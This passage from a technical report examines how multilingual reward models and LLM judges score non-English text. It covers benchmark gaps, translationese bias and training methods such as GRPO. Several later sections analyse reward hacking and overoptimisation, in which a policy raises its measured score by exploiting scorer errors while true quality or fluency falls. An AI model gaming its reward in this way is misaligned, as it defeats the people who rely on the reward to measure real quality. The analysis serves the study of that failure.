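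All the models that Gureja and colleagues tested did worse on the translated items than on the English originals. Judges lost 3% on average and 6% at worst. Reward models with a trained scoring layer and DPO-trained models used as implicit reward models both lost more than 8% on average and more than 13% at worst. Their scores also varied more from language to language. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French, while Tülu 2.5 13B, a trained reward model, scored 75.2% in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi. A developer who tested Tülu only in Portuguese would not learn that it does little better than guessing in Hindi.

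The ten best models lost an average of 2.3 points in reasoning and about 6 in each of the other categories. Some lost much more in chat, the category closest to an assistant's everyday writing. URM Llama 3.1 8B, another trained reward model, lost 20.8 points there, while GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6.

Because the items are the same in every language, Gureja and colleagues could also check whether a model's verdict on an item changes with the language. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when all verdicts match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. No model reached 1, and more accurate models were not always more consistent. Llama 3 70B was less accurate than Gemma 2 9B (71.8% against 76.6%), but its verdicts in other languages matched its English ones more often.

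Some of the gap to English comes from how the test was translated. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker open translation model, scores fell by 1 to 3 points. Judges lose about as much on average between English and the other languages, so translation errors may explain a good part of their loss, but are less likely to explain a drop of 13% or 20 points.

Scores were also higher in languages with more data, and the score for Portuguese, the highest, was about six points above the lowest. But nearly all of the languages in M-RewardBench are in class 3 or above on a common scale of language resources, which runs from 0 (least) to 5 (most). Accuracy could be much lower in languages such as Yoruba or Khmer, which the benchmark doesn't test.

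### Why these scores say little about fluency

Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate to produce both responses in each M-RewardBench item, apart from those in a small additional set, and took the label for the better response from the English original. A reward model could therefore get every item right by judging content and ignoring grammar. Penalizing translationese wouldn't raise its score, because both responses contain it. They also removed prompts about English grammar because these don't carry over to other languages.

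Their check with native speakers was also about content. The speakers agreed with the labels on 80% to 87% of the sampled items in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish before filtering and corrections, and on 94% to 98% afterwards. Most disagreements were in the safety category, where a speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal.

The additional set comes closer to testing wording. It contains pairs of translations of the same text, between English and either German or Chinese, which human translators had rated from 1 to 6. Each easy pair contains the best and worst of several translations, while the translations in a hard pair have similar ratings. On translations into German, GPT-4o chose correctly in 95% of the easy pairs and 61% of the hard ones. With 100 hard pairs, the margin of error is almost 10 points either way, so 61% is barely distinguishable from guessing. For Chinese,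 it chose correctly in 80% of the hard pairs. The ratings cover accuracy as well as style, so the set doesn't test fluency alone. But the hard pairs resemble on-policy training, where a scorer compares several responses from one model that may differ only slightly.

Two of the five categories in *MM-Eval* (2024), a benchmark in 18 languages by Son and colleagues, are also relevant. The linguistics category tests knowledge of a language, such as telling apart words that sound the same. The category called language hallucination tests whether a scorer notices when a response slips into another language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, report these accuracies for a range of judges, in per cent:

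| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench (23 languages) | MM-Eval, linguistics | MM-Eval, language hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 85.8 | 79.2 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 88.1 | 82.5 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.7 | 88.8 | 87.6 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 67.8 |
| mR3-Qwen3-8B | 90.1 | 88.6 | 84.9 | 67.3 |

Gureja and colleagues measured 81.1% for GPT-4o on M-RewardBench, so only scores from the same study are safe to compare. In this table, the gap between English and the other languages is under three points for every judge. The scores for language hallucination are much lower, even though a switch of language should be one of the easiest wording faults to spot.

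The last two rows show the effect of further training. mR3 (Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) is a family of judges for 72 languages that reason in writing before they give a score. The version in the table is Qwen3-8B after finetuning, which raised its average on MM-Eval from 82.2% to 85.3%, mostly through gains of about 7 points each in reasoning and safety. Its linguistics score rose by 1.1 points, and its language hallucination score fell by 0.5. In the smaller 4B version, the linguistics score fell by 0.4 points. These results show that mR3 judges answers better than its base model does, but give little reason to think that it judges prose better.

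A high score in the linguistics category also doesn't mean that a judge prefers natural writing. Choosing which of two similar-sounding words fits a sentence tests vocabulary, and an answer with no wrong words can still follow English phrasing throughout.

### Reward models trained in English

A developer with no preference data in a language may hope to use a reward model trained on English. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) cites two encouraging results. Wu and colleagues (2024) saw gains in summarisation and dialogue from applying reward models across languages. Hong and colleagues (2025) found strong transfer from English on a multilingual version of RewardBench, where English-trained reward models could even beat ones trained in the target language.

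This result is less surprising given what such a benchmark measures. If the labels depend on content, a reward model needs to have learned what makes an answer good, and to have learned the language well enough to recognise a good answer. It can learn what makes an answer good from English preference data, which are plentiful, and much of the language from multilingual pretraining. The result supports using an English-trained reward model to assess helpfulness in, say, Korean. It does not show whether the model can tell natural Korean from stilted Korean, because English preference pairs contain no examples of that difference.

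### Scoring a translation of the response

Another option is to translate the response into English and score the translation. If $T$ is the translation program and $r_{\text{en}}$ an English reward model, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{en}}\big(T(x),\,T(y)\big)$$

If responses are translated into English before the reward model scores them, two responses with the same translation always receive the same score. The Norwegian phrases *den første konge* and *den første kongen* both become "the first king", so the policy receives no penalty for the missing ending. Translation programs are trained to write good English, and they usually do so even when the input has a wrong preposition or a compound split in two, so the reward model scores the grammar of the translation rather than that of the original response.

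Translating text into English before scoring it can rank unidiomatic phrases above idiomatic ones. The Norwegian annotation guidelines mark down *gjøre en forskjell* as a calque, but it translates word for word into the natural English "make a difference". Similarly, the unidiomatic Swedish *Stackars lilla sak* becomes "Poor little thing", while the natural *Din stackare* has no such exact counterpart, and a program that translates literally may well turn it into something odd. Because wording copied from English translates back into English best, this kind of scoring can reward translationese even when the reward model judges the English correctly.

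According to Gureja and colleagues, the developers of Okapi, a translated resource in 26 languages, had ChatGPT rank English translations of their models' responses, then trained a reward model on the rankings. Such a reward model may read the original text, but its training labels cannot reflect faults that disappeared in translation.

In work on multilingual reasoning, She et al. (2024) used a translation model as the scorer, ranking each non-English solution by how well the model could predict the correct English solution from it. This is a sensible way to check the steps in mathematics, but when used to judge writing, it probably favours sentences that align easily with English.

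### Judging fluency directly

To test whether judges can assess writing in a language, researchers need responses written directly in that language and ratings by people who speak it. Whitehouse and colleagues built the MENLO dataset for this purpose. It has 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, including several each of English and Spanish. Native speakers translated human-written English prompt templates and adapted them to the region. Large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, then wrote two responses to each prompt, and at least three native speakers rated both from 1 to 5.

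Each prompt belongs to one of four dimensions, which are fluency (1,820 prompts), tone, tone suited to the region, and factual accuracy about the region. For fluency, Whitehouse and colleagues ask whether a response is coherent, clear and free of grammatical errors, compared with the writing of an expert native speaker. This is slightly broader than this report's definition of fluency, because a well-phrased but incoherent answer would lose marks.

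The annotators agreed well. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.84 overall and 0.82 for fluency. So people can rate fluency consistently if they get clear instructions and pass a screening test, even though Guo and colleagues found it difficult to collect reliable ratings of naturalness.

Whitehouse and colleagues gave eight models the same grading instructions and tested them on about 1,770 of the pairs. They checked whether each model graded the first response higher, the second higher, or both equally, and compared this with the human result. Random choice among the three outcomes would match the human result a third of the time. When the models were given one response at a time, they matched it in 37% to 45% of cases. When they were given both responses together and graded each, they matched it in 50% to 59%. GPT-4.1, for instance, went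 from 41.7% to 59.2%.

The first figures are probably low partly because most human grades are near 4. A judge that grades each response separately will often give both a 4, which counts as a tie. Showing the judge three graded examples hardly helped, but showing it both responses together let it compare them. The choice of format therefore matters when developers collect rewards. Samuel and colleagues' judge uses the weaker format, giving each Norwegian response its own score from 1 to 10, although a ten-point scale should produce fewer ties.

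These figures cover all four dimensions. Whitehouse and colleagues also report how well Qwen3-4B matched the human grades on individual dimensions, using macro-F1. For each grade, this measure combines how often the judge is right when it gives that grade with the share of responses deserving the grade that it finds. The results are averaged equally over the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. When shown both responses, Qwen3-4B scored 32.2 on fluency, 43.1 on tone and 22.5 on regional accuracy.

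A small judge model was much worse at grading fluency than tone, although people agreed with each other almost equally well on both. Part of the difference may arise because fluency grades are higher on average (4.0, against 3.5 for tone) and vary less, so there are probably fewer clear failures to recognise. Training helped by at most 5.7 points, leaving the fluency score below 38.

That training used reinforcement learning, with the human grades as the target. For each of the two responses, the judge earned 1 point for the exact grade and half a point for a grade one away. It earned another point for putting the responses in the right order. If people gave grades of 4 and 3, a judge that gave 5 and 3 would receive 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 points, and one that gave 3 and 3 would receive 1.5. Without the point for order, half credit for near misses reduced Qwen3-4B's preference accuracy from 58.3%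 to 51.5%, presumably because middling grades became a safe way to earn points. With both, accuracy reached 60.0%, compared with 57.1% before training. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, improved from 56.3% to 62.6%, the best result in the study.

The best judge Whitehouse and colleagues tested implied the wrong preference in more than a third of the pairs, though they describe its agreement as comparable to that of human annotators. They tested only judges from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

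A judge trained on the English data alone did worse across the 47 varieties than the same model without any training. English-trained reward models, by contrast, do well on translated benchmarks. The simplest explanation is that the ability to judge content carries over between languages but the ability to judge native-like writing does not. But each variety contributes only about 95 training pairs, so the English-only judge also had far less data to learn from. A fair test would give it as many English pairs as the multilingual judge had in total.

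Much of the difference in accuracy between languages could be noise, because there are only about 38 test pairs per variety. The trained Qwen3-4B judge did best in Turkish, where it was right in 82.1% of pairs, and worst in Bengali, at 37.9%, a spread of 44 points. If it were equally good in all 47 varieties, at 60%, chance alone would be expected to produce a spread of about 35 points. Accuracy did not follow the amount of data available for a language.

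Whitehouse and colleagues then trained a policy using their judge as the reward, one of several attempts to reward fluency directly.

### Do judges prefer machine-translated text?

Random mistakes would weaken a scorer's signal, but mistakes that consistently favour one kind of wording are more dangerous because a policy can learn to produce that wording. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether judges favour machine-translated text.

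Zhang and colleagues chose 30 languages, ten each from the high-, medium- and low-resource groups, and took 200 items per language from Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset. For each item, the judge compares a reference text, which the researchers describe as human-authored, with a machine version made by back-translating the reference with NLLB. The two versions differ in length by at most 5%. The judge sees every pair in both orders because many judges favour whichever response comes first.

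Let $y_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers the machine version of item $i$ in the original order and 0 if it prefers the reference, and let $\bar y_i$ be the same for the reversed order. The severity of the bias is

$$S_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\,[\,y_i = 1 \wedge \bar y_i = 1\,]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\,[\,y_i = \bar y_i\,]}$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in 200 items a judge chooses the machine version in both orders 24 times and the reference in both orders 136 times, and changes its mind in the remaining 40. The formula drops those 40, and the severity is 24 / (24 + 136), or 15%.

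A judge that chose at random would score about 50%, so a severity of 15% means the judge usually prefers the reference. Only a figure above 50% would show an overall preference for machine translation.

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o shows little bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. In a variant of the test where the machine version also contains a factual or logical error, the severity of the bias in Qwen3, the model they later finetuned, rises from 8% in high-resource languages to 13% in low-resource ones. It rises from 9% to 27% on a similar test with Aya, a collection of instructions and answers, and from 7% to 17% on the news summaries of XL-Sum. The highest value for a single language is 47%, for Yoruba on Aya.

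None of these averages is near 50%. The increase is what one would expect if judges guess more often in languages they understand less well. It also fits a real preference for machine translation that the added error usually outweighs. The variant cannot separate these two explanations. Moreover, in the published Chinese examples for Aya and XL-Sum, the text with the error is the reference with a few words changed, and contains no back-translation. If the other items are similar, those figures measure how well a judge detects errors in content.

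The test without added errors is cleaner but also flawed, because most of its references must be translations. They come from Belebele, which has the same passages and questions in 122 language variants. At most one variant can be the original, and the others were most likely translated from English. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe the references as human-authored or high-quality translations. For most languages, then, the judge is comparing a careful translation with a machine's translation of that translation, rather than native writing with translationese.

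The Belebele results can therefore show only whether a judge prefers machine translation to human translation, not how it would treat text originally written in Zulu. If judges favour anything that resembles English, they might prefer even the human translation to native prose, and this test would not detect that. The bias against native writing could be larger than the bias measured here.

Some languages appear in more than one test, so they allow a rough comparison. Qwen3's severity in Amharic is 12% on Belebele, 38% on Aya and 30% on XL-Sum, and in Zulu it is 12% on Belebele and 34% on Aya. The lower figures on Belebele would make sense if its references were already translations, since the two texts would then differ less in the feature being tested. But the figures may also be lower because Belebele's added error, a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, is easier to catch than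 a changed phrase in a summary. A decisive test would compare unaltered texts by native writers with machine and human translations of the same content, with no added errors.

### Two proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues suggest that two properties of machine-translated text mislead judges. One is closeness to English inside the model. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Because most pretraining text is English, the model may process other languages in a form close to its English one, and may treat closeness to that form as a sign of quality. Zhang and colleagues measure it as

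$$\text{LAS}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos\big(\mathbf h_l(x),\,\mathbf c_{\text{en},l}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf h_l(x)$ is the representation of text $x$ in layer $l$, $\mathbf c_{\text{en},l}$ is the average representation of English text in that layer, and $L$ is the number of layers. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The reference's score minus the machine version's score is negative when the machine version is closer to English.

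The other property is predictability given the English. Zhang and colleagues show the model an English translation of the text, $x_{\text{en}}$, and compute how surprising it finds each of the $T$ tokens that follow:

$$\text{CSS}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\big(x_t \mid x_{\text{en}},\,x_{<t}\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is token $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. If the machine version averages 1.5 and the reference 2.0, their ratio is 0.75, and any ratio below 1 means that the machine version is easier to predict. The measure is the negative of the average log-probability that Kunz and colleagues used for Swedish. In their tests, an English line in the prompt shifted the models towards translationese. A judge's prompt can also include English in real training. For example, Samuel and colleagues' judge reads an English reference answer before it scores the Norwegian response.

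The machine version won more often when it was closer to English, and its wins clustered at low ratios of surprise. These correlations do not establish that either property causes the verdict. Machine translation tends to use common words and simple constructions, which are easy to predict and may also strike a judge as clear. The machine version may also deserve to win when the reference contains a mistake. To isolate the cause, a researcher would have to make a text more English-like without otherwise changing its quality.

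The evidence on closeness to English is also inconsistent. The main text reports that the machine version's win rate falls as the difference in closeness grows. An appendix reports that for ordinary judges it rises, and describes the same quantity as a divergence in structure between a translation and its source. The two statements cannot both be true of the same quantity. In the published Chinese example, the machine version also replaces everyday words with literary ones, such as 乃 for "is", so a judge that preferred it would probably not be responding to English influence.

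### A judge trained to ignore translationese

Zhang and colleagues also built a judge, DIBJudge, that is meant to disregard both properties. They finetuned Qwen3 on the same data as mR3 but placed a small additional network in front of it. This network turns the input into two separate representations. The judge bases its verdict on one of them, and the other serves as a place to collect the misleading information and is used only in training. The loss has four parts:

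$$\text{total loss} = V + a\,C + b\,M + c\,O$$

$V$ is the usual loss for training the judge to give the right verdict. $C$ limits how much information about the input the judge's representation can hold, which pushes it to keep only what the verdict requires. $M$ trains the other representation to capture closeness to English and predictability. $O$ penalises any correlation between the two representations, to keep what one captures out of the other. $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights of the last three parts.

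The 8B version scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench, against 88.6% for mR3 at the same size. It also reached 90.5% in MM-Eval's linguistics category and 74.2% in language hallucination, both higher than any judge in the earlier table. The severity of the bias, in per cent and with the added errors, changed as follows:

| Test | Language resources | Qwen3 before finetuning | Ordinary finetuning | DIBJudge |
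|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | High | 8.1 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Belebele | Medium | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| Belebele | Low | 12.6 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| Aya | High | 9.1 | 10.3 | 4.3 |
| Aya | Medium | 11.1 | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Aya | Low | 27.2 | 26.6 | 16.4 |
| XL-Sum | High | 7.1 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| XL-Sum | Medium | 9.5 | 12.3 | 1.2 |
| XL-Sum | Low | 17.2 | 16.8 | 6.9 |

Ordinary finetuning made little difference to the severity and often increased it on Aya and XL-Sum. DIBJudge reduced it everywhere. Zhang and colleagues write that the improvement is strongest in low-resource languages, but these figures suggest the opposite. On Belebele, DIBJudge reduced the severity relative to ordinary finetuning by about 84% in high-resource languages and 17% in low-resource ones. The proportional reduction is also smallest in low-resource languages on Aya and XL-Sum.

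An experiment that varied parts of the method gives some support to the two proposed causes, closeness to English and predictability. The severity was 42% when the second representation was trained on neither property, 31% when it was trained on closeness to English alone, 28% on predictability alone, and 15% on both. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the training changed the verdicts. It is still indirect, because removing these properties from the judge's representation may also remove other properties that go with them.

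The most telling result for fluency comes from a linear classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained to tell, from the judge's representation of a text, whether the text came from a person or a machine translator. The classifier was right 82.4% of the time with ordinary finetuning and 50.3% of the time, about chance, with DIBJudge.

They count this as a success, and for a judge of content it is. But a judge that cannot tell human writing from machine translation has no basis for preferring the human version when the content is equal. It can still reject a machine translation that contains an error, which would explain the low figures in the table. DIBJudge could also retain some sensitivity to wording, because a linear classifier may miss subtler traces of translation. If it does not, using it as a reward would stop pushing the policy towards translationese but would not push it towards natural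 prose.

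## How can optimising against a flawed reward damage the language?

A reward model's errors affect the policy only through the scores it gives responses. They harm the language if worse wording scores higher than better wording, or if the model rewards something that tends to come with worse wording. The formula for the optimal policy, stated earlier without proof, shows how far an error of a given size can shift the policy's phrasing.

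### From a scoring error to a change in wording

The training objective for a single prompt, with $x$ left out of the notation, is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. The standard way to enforce this is to subtract $\lambda\big(\sum_y\pi(y)-1\big)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant to be found, and then set the derivative for each response to zero:

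$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives $\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where the constant $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the only maximum, because $J$ is strictly concave when $\beta$ is positive. Statisticians call this reweighting of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ exponential tilting.

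When two responses are compared, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting an error in the reward instead of improving its output. If the worse of two outputs has the higher score, training makes that output too probable.

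Suppose the reference model says goodbye with the natural *sees neste gang* 90% of the time and with the calque *jeg vil se deg neste gang* the other 10%. The calque's share under the best policy depends on its advantage in score and on $\beta$:

| Score advantage of the calque | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 15% | 23% |
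| 0.2 | 23% | 45% | 86% |

For example, an advantage of 0.2 with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the odds of the calque from 1/9 to $e^2/9$, or about 0.82, which is a share of 45%. Only the advantage divided by $\beta$ matters, so halving the penalty has the same effect as doubling the error.

Training would reach these shares if it ran to completion and the network could represent the best policy exactly, but real runs stop earlier. Samuel and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. If they had used the raw scores from their judge's ten-point scale and trained to the optimum, an advantage of 0.2 points would have multiplied the odds by $e^{20}$, almost 500 million. They did neither, so the formula shows the direction of the pressure on their policy but does not predict its final wording.

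### A scorer that is blind to fluency

If the natural phrase and the calque always get the same score, the exponential factor is 1 and the calque stays at 10%. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, proves this for any responses with equal reward. The proof also covers the policy before it reaches the optimum, for idealised training that multiplies each response's probability by a function of its reward. The calque can stay at 10% even as the policy becomes much more helpful, as long as helpful and unhelpful answers contain it equally often.

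In actual training, the most helpful of eight sampled responses may happen to contain the calque, and the update then makes the calque more probable as well. Such accidents should roughly cancel out over many prompts. Each update also changes weights used for other prompts and phrases, so wording can drift even where the scores don't favour the change. A blind scorer corrects neither this drift nor existing faults, so the reward doesn't push a policy that starts with 40% calques to write fewer.

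### A scorer that favours unnatural text

Even a small bias towards unnatural wording matters if it is consistent, because its effect keeps growing with further optimisation. A judge that scores in whole numbers has a bias of 0.05 points if it gives the calque an 8 instead of a 7 in 15% of cases, but does the same for the natural phrase in only 10%. Nobody would notice this by reading a few dozen verdicts.

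The damage also depends on how the reference model writes. With a reward advantage of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, a calque that the reference model uses once in 10,000 times rises to about 7 in 10,000, while one that it uses half the time rises to 88%. A biased scorer therefore does the most harm where the reference model has no strong preference. The Swedish minimal pairs suggest that such cases are common, since most of the models tested on them had no reliable preference for idiomatic sentences.

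It is still unclear whether judges favour translationese over native prose (see the previous section). If they do, the same calculation applies to every construction they overrate.

### Random errors

Some errors vary each time the same response is scored. Samuel and colleagues sample their judge's verdicts with some randomness, so a response can get a 7 one time and an 8 the next. The objective contains only the expected score, so errors that average to zero do not change the optimum. They do make individual updates less reliable, so training needs more samples to make the same progress.

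A trained reward model usually gives a text the same score every time, so its errors stay attached to particular texts. Optimisation then selects texts that are good and also texts that the model happens to overrate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case. If the measured score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution, the share of a measured gain that is real is

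$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the noise in the reward and the true quality have equal variances, half of the gain in score reflects a real gain in quality. Quality still rises with the score, but more slowly than it appears to. This kind of noise makes optimisation less efficient but does not by itself make the text worse.

Scoring errors that average zero can still change the wording if they vary more on one kind of text than on another. The exponential gives extra weight to large positive errors, and for normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ its average is $e^{s^2/(2\beta^2)}$. Suppose there are many responses of each kind, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on natural text and 0.2 on translated text. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of translated text rise by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, so an initial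 share of 10% becomes 33%. If the errors varied more on idiomatic text, perhaps because the scorer often misreads idioms, the shift would be towards natural text.

### Disfluency that comes with something the scorer rewards

Even a reward model that judges content perfectly can make the language worse if good content tends to come with bad wording. This could happen with longer answers, which often need more complex sentences and technical terms. A language model that learned about a subject mainly in English may also have to fall back on English phrasing to explain it.

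Suppose two thirds of the reference model's answers are short and one third are detailed. Calques appear in 5% of the short answers and 20% of the detailed ones, or 10% overall. The reward doesn't depend on wording, but it is 0.2 higher for detailed answers. Optimising against it with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the share of detailed answers from 33% to 79%, and the share of answers with a calque from 10% to 17%.

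This figure cannot exceed 20%, however much weight the reward for detail gets, because the scorer does not change the wording within detailed answers. The damage is therefore more limited than under a direct bias, where the calque could completely replace the natural wording. The limit is less reassuring if the scorer keeps rewarding extra length, because the policy can then shift to very long answers with still more calques.

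Measured fluency would be lower after training here, and a researcher might blame the scorer's weakness in the language. Comparing answers of similar length and detail would help separate the two causes. If fluency has fallen overall but is unchanged among detailed answers, the policy is probably just producing more detailed answers.

### Different score levels for different languages

A scorer may give Norwegian answers one point less than equally good English ones. This makes no difference if every response to a Norwegian prompt is in Norwegian, because the deduction multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, $e^{-1/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ removes this factor. The deduction also cancels in a preference pair when both responses are in the same language.

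The difference matters once the policy sometimes answers the same prompt in English, because the English responses then have an unearned advantage. The table for the calque also applies to the choice of language. If 10% of responses are in English before training and they score 0.2 higher, training raises the English share to 45% at $\beta = 0.1$.

Developers can also use such a gap deliberately. Samuel and colleagues capped the score of English replies, which discourages English but doesn't measure the quality of the Norwegian replies. If six Norwegian answers in a group score 6 and two English ones score 2, the average is 5, so the update makes the Norwegian answers more probable and the English ones less so.

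A difference in the spread of scores between languages changes how much the policy learns from the scorer in each. If a scorer uses only half as much of its scale in Norwegian as in English, every score gap between Norwegian answers is half as large, which has the same effect as doubling $\beta$ for Norwegian. The policy then learns less from the scorer in Norwegian, including from its errors, unless the developer rescales the scores.

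### How group normalisation magnifies small errors

Many developers do rescale them. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and similar methods, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the training program turns their scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and responses with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

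If seven of eight responses score 7 and one scores 8, the mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The 8 is 0.875 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65. If seven responses score 1 and one scores 10, the mean is 2.125 and the standard deviation is about 2.98, so the advantage of the 10 is also about 2.65. The update is therefore as strong for a small difference, which the judge might not repeat if it scored the responses again, as for the difference between a terrible answer and an excellent one.

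These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of responses. Samuel and colleagues use the sample version, which divides by one less than that number, so both advantages would be 2.47 in their training. They also assign a score of 3 when they cannot extract a number from the judge's output. If this happened to one response in a group where all the others scored 7, that response would get an advantage of −2.47 even if it was good.

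Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A response that scores 8 when the other seven score 7 then has an advantage of 0.875, and one that scores 10 when the other seven score 1 has an advantage of 7.875, so the larger difference counts nine times as much.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain when dividing by the standard deviation does harm. They treat each score as true quality plus noise. The division gives every prompt the same total weight, even when all the responses are equally good and only noise separates their scores. In their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and a trained reward model, leaving out the division raised the win rate on a set of creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the margins of error overlap slightly. On mathematics, where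 a program checks the answer and the reward has no noise, leaving it out made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, reaches a similar conclusion by deriving a lower bound on the noise in an update. The bound grows as the reward variance shrinks.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure in a model trained to recommend films. The reward for each film was the share of Reddit users who had suggested it. A film named by only one of 40 users produced the same advantage as one named by all 40 if no other recommendation list in the group contained a suggested film. One run with this reward became unstable, and its KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47. A version that controlled the length of the lists trained normally, so this effect alone does not explain the collapse.

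The effect on wording depends on what else varies in the group. Suppose 10% of responses contain a calque that the scorer overrates by 0.2, and the responses are otherwise equally good. The standard deviation of the scores is then 0.06, and the calque's normalised advantage over the natural phrase is 0.2 / 0.06, or 3.3. A bias of 0.002 would give the same normalised advantage. If the responses also differ in content, and this gives the scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the normalised advantage from the 0.2 bias is only about 0.2.

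A small language bias therefore has little effect while the answers differ in content. As training removes the bad answers, the remaining ones become more alike in content, and bias about wording should account for more of the difference in their scores. Late training would then be riskier than early training, even if the scorer has not changed. Judges that score in whole numbers offer some protection, because eight identical scores produce no update. But once one score differs by a point, that answer gets a full-sized advantage.

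Normalisation also invalidates the exact optimum derived above. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates where training settles when the reward includes a bonus for diversity. Dividing by the standard deviation moved the balance between two answers by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained models ended up within 0.01 of the predicted values.

### When the score rises and quality falls

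The tilting formula also explains overoptimisation, the stage at which the measured reward still rises while true quality falls. Suppose 89% of a reference model's answers are mediocre, with a true and measured quality of 0. Another 10% are good and score 1 on both. The last 1% are full of stilted phrases that impress the scorer, so their true quality is −1 but they score 1.3. The averages under the best policy are then:

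| Penalty | Measured reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| β = 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.20 | −0.34 |

At first, the policy improves mainly by replacing mediocre answers with good ones, which are ten times as common as stilted ones. When the penalty is weaker, the stilted answers' slightly higher reward outweighs their rarity, and the policy shifts towards them. This shift can't be detected from the measured reward.

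Gao and colleagues first measured this pattern carefully. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

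They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from ordinary ones, with a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$ this is about 5.9 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

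With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

The constants $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{a'/b' - 1}$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, and the whole gain is gone when the divergence reaches 25. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

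Larger proxies lost less gold score as optimisation continued, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. This threshold may not apply to today's models, which start with far more knowledge, but many languages have fewer comparisons than that. Policy size had little effect on where the gold score peaked. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to the policy producing text unlike the proxy's training data, where the features the proxy rewards, such as length, no longer indicate quality.

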